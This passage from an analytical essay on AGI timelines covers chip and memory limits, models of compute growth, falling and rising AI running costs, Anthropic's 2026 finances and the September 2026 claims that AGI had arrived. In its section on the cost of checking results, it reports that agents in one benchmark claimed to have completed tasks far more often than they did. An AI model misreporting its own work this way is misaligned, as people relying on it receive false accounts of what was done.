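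Dettmers also argues that cost will limit scaling. Each further step in AI ability takes several times as much computation as the last. While chips improved exponentially, companies could pay for this with a steady increase in spending. Without better chips, their spending has to grow exponentially too, so he gave scaling one or perhaps two more years. He doesn't think a superintelligence could escape the problem, because it would need the same memory and factories as everyone else.

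His conclusion also depends on his definition of AGI, which requires it to do physical work. He thinks robots will have little effect because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. Someone who accepts everything he says about chips could still expect AI to do most office jobs.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the AI company Together AI, answered him a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that better software could get much more out of existing hardware, because even the best training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can do, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Fu also argues that today's models are a poor guide to what today's hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had barely begun to contribute.

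Fu is right that utilisation could improve, but going from his figure of 20% to a perfect 100% would only multiply training compute by five. Training compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so that equals only 14 months of growth, and companies could make this gain only once. Low utilisation when running models partly supports Dettmers. To produce each word, a chip has to read an enormous number of weights from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle for much of that time. Software can help by handling many requests together, but it can't remove the delay.

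Dettmers's argument about memory has held up best over the past year. Memory is the scarcest part of an AI chip, and Epoch AI finds that memory's share of designers' spending on components rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. Designers are still adding more memory to their chips, though. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

Dettmers's forecast for AI progress has done much worse. He wrote that scaling had produced unimpressive results in 2025, but the time horizon METR measures has since grown from about five hours to about a working week. His two-year forecast runs until the end of 2027, so scaling could still stall when he predicted. The gains of 2026 don't prove him wrong about scaling either, because METR doesn't attribute the acceleration at Anthropic to faster growth in training compute. But if AI can improve this fast for other reasons,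 it could keep improving after chips stop getting better. Dettmers gave some evidence for this himself when he noted that Moonshot AI, a small Chinese company, had come close to the leading models with few resources. He also preferred its model to one of Anthropic's for programming.

Companies can also buy more chips when individual chips stop improving, and the growth in packaging capacity reflects this. Buying more chips costs more than waiting for better ones, but companies can continue as long as they can get enough funding, memory and electricity.

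Fu's point about the delay between chips and models is harder to check. Nesov expected the chips arriving in 2026 to allow flagship models about ten times as large by around the end of the year. AI companies don't usually publish the size of their models, so outsiders can't tell how much of this year's progress came from the new hardware.

### Earlier predictions of a limit

People have predicted the end of rapid compute growth before. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computation as a famous model from 2012, and concluded that such growth couldn't last long. That increase is a little over fivefold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute was still growing by a factor of four to five each year.

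In a study published in 2024, Epoch AI also examined whether this growth could continue until 2030. It considered power, chip production, training data and delays inside very large clusters, and concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. If Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations, that run would be 200 times larger. If the computing used for training grows fourfold each year, developers would reach that size in 3.8 years, around the start of 2030, so they are roughly on schedule. However, the hardest years are still ahead, and the tightest constraint on chip production has moved from packaging to memory.

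Hardware progress does face physical limits, though people have tended to place them too early. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that conventional GPUs will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom. Dettmers also expects meaningful improvement to end, but sooner.

### What slower compute growth would do to AI progress

Whitfill and colleagues, one of whom works at METR, tried to calculate how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. Their model has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute:

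growth in time horizon = k × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Growth here means the change in the logarithm, so a doubling counts the same at any size. They estimate k at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They also assume that, in the long run, algorithms improve in proportion to how fast experimental compute grows. Both terms in the brackets then scale with compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

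They tested the first part on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families. Each developer trained the different-sized models in its family in nearly the same way, so most of the difference between them comes from compute. If the theory is right, each family should form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, and the lines should have the same slope. With a single slope for all 30 data points, compute explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used it. The lines flattened slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues call the result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

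They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute keeps growing at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In that scenario, AI with a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones before the slowdown begins.

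A simpler example shows the size of the effect. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is:

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8

At four months per doubling, that takes about 15 months. If compute growth halved and the doubling time rose to eight months, it would take about 30 months. The best models have already made some of this progress. Starting from 40 hours, a working week, about two doublings remain, which would take eight months at the faster pace and 16 at the slower one.

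Growth in AI compute could plausibly slow by half later in the decade. SK Hynix expects the market for AI data-centre infrastructure to grow by 40% a year until 2030. If each dollar also buys 40% more computation every year, total compute would roughly double annually, which on a logarithmic scale is half as fast as quadrupling. If Dettmers is right that computation per dollar is no longer improving, growth would be slower still. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues would then be too optimistic, because it assumes that computation per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

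The delays could be longer for two other reasons. First, when Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the flattening at the top of their graph, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. Second, the Llama and Qwen models came out before any AI had reached a one-hour horizon. Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so a given increase in compute may have lengthened those models' horizons by an unusually large amount.

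A bigger problem for the model is that AI has improved faster over the past year than it would predict. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. At the seven-month doubling time that Whitfill and colleagues started from, AI would have reached a horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, around the beginning of 2028, but it got there in about 15 months. For their rule to hold, compute growth would also have had to roughly double. It may have risen, especially if Anthropic moved more chips to experiments, but nobody has published figures that show a change that large. Reinforcement learning may also have given AI companies a better way to turn compute into ability, which would change k.

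The model also leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which is the mechanism behind forecasts of the earliest arrival dates for AGI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their results to hold only until such a process takes off. When they add human researchers to the model in an appendix, halving the growth of compute slows growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, because companies keep hiring.

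The same equation can include AI labour. If AI multiplied researchers' output by another 2.5 every year, halving compute growth would leave the time horizon growing only about 10–25% more slowly than before, depending on how fast compute had been growing. If AI raised their output 2.5-fold only once, the time horizon's growth would eventually slow as much as it would without AI's help.

The exact dates deserve little weight, because the same framework implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The more useful result is that a slowdown in compute causes little delay if the goal is close and a long delay if it is far away.

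### Building the first AGI and running millions of copies

How long a chip shortage would delay AGI depends on how much more training compute AGI requires. If it requires a training run four times as large as today's biggest, slowing the growth of training compute from fourfold to twofold a year would extend the wait from one year to two. If it requires 100 times as much, the wait would grow from 3.3 years to 6.6. A shortage is therefore a minor concern for forecasts of AGI in 2027, but it could add years to forecasts that assume several more generations of much larger models.

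Running AGI widely takes far more hardware than training it. A company with a million H100 chips, which would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, might use 200,000 of them to train an AGI. If each copy of the AGI needs one chip, the company can run 200,000 copies on those same chips after training. That is many times the research staff of any AI company. But giving one copy each to ten million office workers would take ten million chips, ten times as many as the company owns.

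Even the company would face limits, because a chip that runs an artificial researcher can't also run that researcher's experiments. The AI Futures Project allows an Automated Coder 5% of compute, which would be 50,000 chips in this example.

Long-term contracts make the shortage very uneven. SK Hynix has signed these contracts with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies, typically for five years. The companies closest to building AGI are among these customers or get their chips from them. Smaller firms, universities and most employers have to compete for what remains, and American export controls have largely shut Chinese buyers out of the market for HBM. If AGI arrived in 2028, it would arrive during a memory shortage that SK Hynix expects to last at least two more years. Its developer could use it at once for AI research, while most employers waited for chips or paid whatever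 the chips' owners charged.

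## Must AI become cheaper first, and is it getting cheaper?

The price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year, because better software and smaller models have so far lowered it much more than scarce chips have raised it. High running costs could therefore delay the wide use of AGI by a year or two, but they are unlikely to stop a company from building it. It is less clear whether companies can afford to keep building larger models until one is good enough to be AGI.

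### Three costs that move in different directions

People who argue about whether AI is getting cheaper may be talking about any of three costs.

A company pays to train a leading model once and spreads that cost over all its customers. Training compute has grown much faster than chip prices have fallen, so each generation of models costs more to train than the last.

Another is the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a certain score on a mathematics test, with whichever model does it most cheaply at the time. This cost is falling fast.

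The third is the cost of running the newest agent on a long task, which customers pay each time. It has been rising because the newest models often generate far more text before they finish and people give them longer tasks.

Suppose a model solves a one-hour programming problem for $10. A year later, computation of the same quality costs a tenth as much, so the same problem costs $1. By then the newest agent can solve a ten-hour problem, but doing so takes 30 times as much computation as the one-hour problem, so it costs $30. Using the best agent on the longest problem it can solve therefore costs three times as much as it did a year earlier, even though the cost per hour of human work replaced has fallen from $10 to $3.

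### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

The most careful public measurement comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They counted the tokens each model used on a benchmark and multiplied them by the lowest price that any provider charged at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × score + c × time

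The last term gives the yearly change in price for the same score. The main results cover only models that improved on earlier ones in score or price, because a customer would have little reason to choose the others.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at the same score | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
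| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

A number below one means that the price rose, so the result for SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the three benchmarks that resembles an agent's work, is compatible with no fall in price. The estimates also shrink to between 1.6- and 7-fold when Gundlach and colleagues include every model.

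Part of the fall came from competition between AI companies. To remove this effect, the paper looked at open models only. Anyone can download and run these, so no company can charge much more than the cost of computing. After the paper also divided out hardware improvements, a roughly threefold fall per year remained, which it credits to better algorithms. Most of the decline could therefore continue even if Dettmers is right that chips have nearly stopped improving.

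How fast prices fall depends heavily on the ability being measured. Among models with the highest GPQA scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, but among those with the lowest it fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI found an even wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

List prices alone are a poor guide to what AI costs to use, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model needs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price of a million tokens dropped from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 three years later, or roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a case where the number of tokens fell. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because each token cost more, the total cost fell by less than the token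 count. It fell about threefold in eight months, which is a little over fivefold a year.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why these figures may be too optimistic for real work. Companies make many cheap models by training them to imitate larger ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. There may also be a size below which no model can be a good general agent, however well trained.

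### What the newest agents cost

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model, by contrast, rose between 3- and 18-fold a year on the same three benchmarks.

By autumn 2026, models differed greatly. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 77 long computing tasks, such as repairing a broken scientific analysis, with three hours for each. It counted a task as solved if the agent earned at least 95% of the points.

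| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Total cost divided by tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $397 | About $840 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $68 | About $160 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $32 | About $145 |
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $4 | About $19 |

Astra solved five more tasks than Sol and cost about $25,000 more over the whole test, or roughly $5,000 for each extra task. (Several of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes hy4, so its good value for money deserves an independent check.)

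Long runs are expensive because the agent resends its whole growing history to the model at every step. Across all models, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and the third hour for 51%. These estimates leave out the discount providers often give for text a model has already processed, so they overstate the cost of the later hours.

Most of the money also went on failures. Astra cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it didn't. It found nearly all of its solutions within an hour, but the test kept unsolved tasks running until time ran out. If its spending followed the average pattern, a customer who stopped every run after an hour would have paid about $160 per solved task instead of about $840.

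The last few points are expensive on other tests too. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at about $90 a task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of office work on a computer, Opus 4.8 used 50% more tokens than Opus 4.7 and scored about two percentage points higher.

### Are agents getting more expensive than people?

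A higher cost per task matters less if the agent is also doing more work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord proposed measuring an agent's hourly cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by the hours a person would need for it. If tasks get three times as long each year and cost three times as much, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost rises faster than that, the best agents become less and less competitive with people. Ord compared this situation to Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

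He took his figures from a METR graph of how each model's time horizon grows with spending. On each curve he marked the "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and a saturation point, beyond which spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by less than 1%.

METR's human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their most cost-effective, the models cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3). Near the limits of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, while failing half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and concluded that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

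He acknowledged that the graph covered only a few models and that METR seemed to have estimated the prices of the OpenAI models from those of an older, expensive one. The method also makes the hourly cost look too high. It divides a model's budget by its 50% horizon, but that horizon depends partly on the model's successes at much longer tasks, and the budget has to be large enough for those tasks too.

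Ord's analysis is part of a broader argument that recent AI gains have come mostly from spending more on inference. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit. He cites a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model, in which 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. If companies can't afford that, and inference costs are already close to human wages, progress should soon slow.

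Epoch AI agrees that extra inference is often the more efficient choice, but considers the chart weak evidence. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, the chart had few data points, and a better training algorithm can more than double the slope. Ord also looked only at models that were the best available at release, which leaves out how cheap the same ability becomes afterwards.

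Greenblatt made a different objection in February 2026, in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A person also costs ten times as much for ten hours of work as for one, and that doesn't mean human labor is becoming less affordable. Likewise, the cost of running agents can keep rising indefinitely if it rises because they do longer jobs. Only increases relative to what a human would cost for the same job have limited room to continue. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 did not depend on such increases, with some exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

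Greenblatt's distinction is right, but his graphs illustrate it with made-up data, so they can't show which kind of growth was more common. In the comments on *Distinguish between inference scaling*, he added that METR's curves only show what happens if someone cuts an agent off early. An agent optimized for a small budget would probably do better. Ord accepted that some inference growth may be harmless and some troublesome, but he wasn't sure that Greenblatt had found the right way to separate them.

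The data in *The Price of Progress* offer a partial test. Its benchmarks contain the same questions every year, so a rise in the cost of answering them can't be due to longer tasks. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, the measured rate of progress fell by about half on the science questions, but by only about 15% on competition mathematics and 19% on software bugs. Ord therefore seems largely right about the science questions, and Greenblatt about mathematics and programming, where AI has improved most. The software result again rests on just 13 data points.

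METR's time horizon has grown about as fast since Ord wrote as it did before. This is evidence against his argument, but it isn't decisive, because companies can keep up the pace for a while by releasing models as expensive as Astra.

### The cost of an accepted result

Employers don't pay only for the attempts that succeed, and somebody has to find out which ones those are. If they can simply try again after a failure, the average cost is:

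cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $40, a professional charges $60 to check it, and half the attempts succeed. Each accepted result then costs $200.

| Change | Calculation | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|
| None | (40 + 60) / 0.5 | $200 |
| Attempts cost a tenth as much | (4 + 60) / 0.5 | $128 |
| Success rises to 80% | (40 + 60) / 0.8 | $125 |
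| Both | (4 + 60) / 0.8 | $80 |

A tenfold price cut, which takes a year or more at recent rates, helps slightly less than raising the success rate from 50% to 80%. Even if attempts were free, checking would still cost $120.

Trying again often doesn't work, because agents tend to keep failing at the same tasks. If a person has to do the job after a failure, the agent saves money only when the attempt and the check cost less than the success rate multiplied by the human cost. For a job that costs $180 by hand, an agent that succeeds half the time saves $90 of human work on average but costs $100 to run and check, so the employer loses $10 a task. With cheaper attempts, the employer instead gains $26 a task, and with the higher success rate, $44.

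Checking is hard to avoid because agents are bad at judging when they have finished. In the trial by Li and colleagues, 92% of the agents' claims to have completed a task came in runs that never passed. An automatic check made those claims harmless, but most employers don't have one. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an engineering study, found that its largest expense was the labour of writing and calibrating a separate check for each new type of task, and its smallest was electricity. A check that costs $6,000 to build adds $60 per task if it is used for 100 tasks, but 60 cents per task if it is used for 10,000, which favours automating large volumes of similar work first.

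*AutoDataBench* (2026), which had agents write training tasks for other AI models, shows how much the success rate matters. Agents took between 202 and 410 minutes per usable task, and the difference was almost entirely due to how much of their work was rejected. When one agent, Kimi K3, was given a longer session, its spending more than tripled and its usable output roughly tripled, so each usable task still cost about $12.

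The price of the model matters less in such cases than the wide range of prices suggests. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as colleagues in a simulated company, found that a successful run cost between $0.38 and $14.67, a 39-fold difference that depended on the model and how much it reasoned. But if a professional then has to spend half an hour checking the result, even $14.67 is small compared with the cost of that time.

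### When the price matters for AGI

If prices kept falling at the rates in *The Price of Progress*, AI would soon meet the price limits in some definitions of AGI. If they fell five- to tenfold a year, an AI that cost four times LEAP's limit would meet it in seven to ten months, and one that cost $300 an hour would reach the 2023 forecast's limit of $25 in 13 to 19 months. These estimates assume that the price of doing whole jobs falls as fast as the price of answering benchmark questions, which nobody has shown. If it fell only 1.7-fold a year, the slowest rate in the study, the drop from $300 to $25 would take almost five years.

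Wide use depends on the prices customers pay, which can stay high while costs fall. Mantell and Stewart report an estimate that in mid-2026 the supply of tokens was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. When demand outruns supply, the owners of chips can keep much of the saving. Total spending can also rise. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes each unit of computation becoming much cheaper while usage grew even faster.

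Running costs are a much weaker obstacle to automating AI research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If Anthropic spent 5% of that annual total, $2 billion, on artificial researchers that cost $300 an hour, it could run about 760 of them day and night. Together they would work as many hours as about 3,300 people. Few employers would pay $300 an hour for ordinary office work, but a company that expected to reach AGI first would probably pay that for AI research. OpenAI's researchers are already using more coding agents, and the value of that use, at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

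### Can revenue pay for the next model?

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the main figures.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the quarter before | About 144% | About 47% |
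| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on computing capacity it rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

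Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but this is a poor measure of the business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Holders can exchange the notes for shares, so the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did. Accounting rules treat that increase as an expense, although no cash leaves the company.

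Anthropic's spending commitments are a burden. It has agreed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months of September 2026, and about $448 billion by the end of 2030. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. Other contracts, which set no fixed amount, could add $150–175 billion.

An optimist can point out that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Epoch AI cites company projections of a $5.2 billion loss in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was profitable on its adjusted measure. It had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, twice what it owes over the next year. It can also cancel some of its commitments, and others won't begin until it meets certain conditions;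 together these come to about $214 billion. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* quotes OpenAI's optimistic argument that revenue from each generation of models pays for the next.

Sceptics can answer that the cycle is already weakening. Growth fell by two-thirds in one quarter, and adjusted costs grew by about 54% while revenue grew by 47%. Price cuts and discounts reduced the increase in revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year, while its revenue is running at $68 billion a year. To keep computing at its third-quarter share of revenue, a little under 60%, Anthropic will need about $180 billion in revenue a year. It warns investors that the spending may not bring in more revenue.

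Both sides can test their case against Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth. Epoch AI finds that the company's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Revenue has to grow about 41% a quarter to keep up (1.41⁴ ≈ 4). It grew 47% in the third quarter, so it was still just keeping pace. If growth slowed to 25% a quarter, revenue would rise only 2.4-fold a year, and Anthropic would have to borrow more, sell more shares or slow its spending growth.

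Even $895 billion wouldn't sustain the present pace for long. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling each year, it would reach about $640 billion a year by late 2028, more than the company has committed to spend in total by the end of 2030. Its contracts therefore imply that growth will slow, unless it signs much larger ones. The same is true of the whole industry. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year, and two more years of fourfold growth would bring that to $16 trillion, roughly a seventh of the world's annual output.

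A shortage of money, like a shortage of chips, is therefore unlikely to prevent AGI from arriving in 2027 or 2028, but it could add years if AGI needs several more generations of much larger models. According to *METR Time Horizons*, some people at AI companies for this reason expect AGI either within a few years, while spending can still grow quickly, or much later, after many years of smaller gains in efficiency.

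## Do today's systems already count as AGI?

Today's systems don't count as AGI by the definitions behind most forecasts, because they still fail at too much ordinary professional work. They do count by looser definitions, and some people would date AGI's arrival to 2023 or earlier. The debate intensified sharply in September 2026, when the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both announced that AGI had arrived.

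### The announcements of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

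Brockman suggested to reporters that in a couple of years people may date the creation of AGI to about now, and perhaps to Astra, but nobody can check that prediction yet.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived." *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) points out that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his post offered little evidence beyond the number of Nvidia chips that had trained Astra.

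Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a test for his claim. According to The Next Web, Brockman used OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans that means, what the AI has to be smarter at, and which tools it may use. Huang had given a test in March, when he declared AGI on a podcast. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), Huang defined AGI then as the ability to create a $1 billion company. He didn't mention that test in September, and an analyst told Roytburg that Astra's ability to pass it was still hypothetical.

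OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, collects three answers they gave within about ten days. Sam Altman thought OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thought OpenAI was 80% of the way there, and Brockman thought AGI had arrived.

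### When a declaration of AGI was worth money

A reporter at the September briefing asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI. According to Huxiu, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual concept. A year earlier, Microsoft could have lost a great deal if OpenAI had formally declared AGI.

Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI believed that AGI would be too important for any one company to own, so the agreement let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to later technology by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI. The contract didn't make clear how the board should decide this. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies agreed that its exclusive rights would also end once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit.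 Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it doesn't show that a system is AGI, because a company can earn that much without AI.

These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object. On October 28, 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it could otherwise keep until 2030. Microsoft's licence to the models and products, including models built after AGI, would run to 2032 either way.

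In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their definition of AGI and the procedure for determining whether it had been reached hadn't changed. On April 27 they agreed that OpenAI would make its revenue-share payments to Microsoft until 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

Brockman could therefore announce AGI in September without affecting either company's rights or having to convince a panel, so his statement is weaker evidence than a formal declaration under the 2025 contract would have been. The companies had plenty of other commercial reasons to prefer fixed dates, so his freedom to make the statement doesn't show that they changed the contract for that purpose.

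### How researchers would decide

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on the range of tasks it can do and how well it does them compared with people. A general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. It is "competent" if it matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "expert" at the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it beats everyone. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level.

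A system's level still depends on what "most" means. Suppose an AI beats 95% of skilled adults at 60% of cognitive tasks, beats only 40% of them at another 30% of tasks, and fails the rest. It is an expert AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, but falls below the competent level if "most" means nine in ten.

The consultancy Forrester also uses stages, and its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra, in the right harness, has reached the lowest of four. Forrester published the definition it used 13 months earlier, which is better practice than announcing AGI without one, even if Forrester's threshold is low.

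*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the ten-part version of the well-educated-adult definition, has the most detailed scoring system. It starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognition, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities and those into narrow ones, such as induction or spatial scanning. Designers of nearly all major clinical intelligence tests have drawn on this theory since around 2000. Each of the paper's ten abilities counts for a tenth of the total score.

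GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both did well on knowledge and badly on storing long-term memories. The scores date from October 2025, so they are a poor guide to Astra, which came out almost a year later. The total can also hide serious gaps, since a system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory would score 90% even though it couldn't remember the previous day's conversations.

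In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own list of ten mental faculties for comparing AI with ordinary people, according to Huxiu. The list includes social cognition and metacognition (a system's awareness of its own thinking). On this comparison, leading models beat most people at mathematics, factual recall and pattern recognition, but do worse at learning from new experience, keeping track of long conversations and reading social situations. Google DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that most lacked them, which can't be measured properly until those tests exist.

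**Economic value.** OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Wu (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, splits this into three conditions: the system must do a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely by itself. Astra's scores fall as the tests get closer to ordinary jobs. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks), and 41.4% on AutomationBench (simulated office processes).

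Astra's score of 41.4% is hard to reconcile with outperforming people at most work, especially since no model has yet met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff on any task in its trial. However, the score doesn't mean that Astra can do 41.4% of office work, and human clerks might not get 100% either.

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, would look for signs of AGI in interest rates instead. If investors expected AI to do most valuable work, they would expect the economy to grow much faster. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth should add about a point to real interest rates (rates after inflation), so growth of 10% a year would mean real rates of around 10%. Roytburg reports that rates are far below that level and that Astra hardly moved them. She also cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that long-term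 US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases.

This is good evidence that investors don't expect AI to transform the economy soon, but weaker evidence about what AI can do, because AGI could exist inside one company for years before it affected national growth. Investors may also be wrong, as most forecasters were about AI's progress in mathematics.

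The ARC Prize organisation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 games measure efficiency by the number of actions a player needs. Before launching the games, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Astra needed about half as many actions as people when its reasoning was preserved between moves.

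Astra's best run cost almost $19,000, enough to pay for more than a thousand attempts by the human testers, bonuses included. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the games that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales adds that the games test adaptability, which is only one part of human intelligence.

According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop thinks the main thing still missing is invention, and the next version of the group's benchmark will focus on it. Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test of the same ability, in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1910 would have to come up with general relativity.

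### Astra against the proposed tests

AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, starting with Alan Turing's in 1950. It found that no test of AGI is generally accepted and that Astra had never been directly tested for some of the proposed abilities. The table compares the main proposals with the evidence as of September 2026.

| Proposal | What the system must do | Evidence on Astra |
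|---|---|---|
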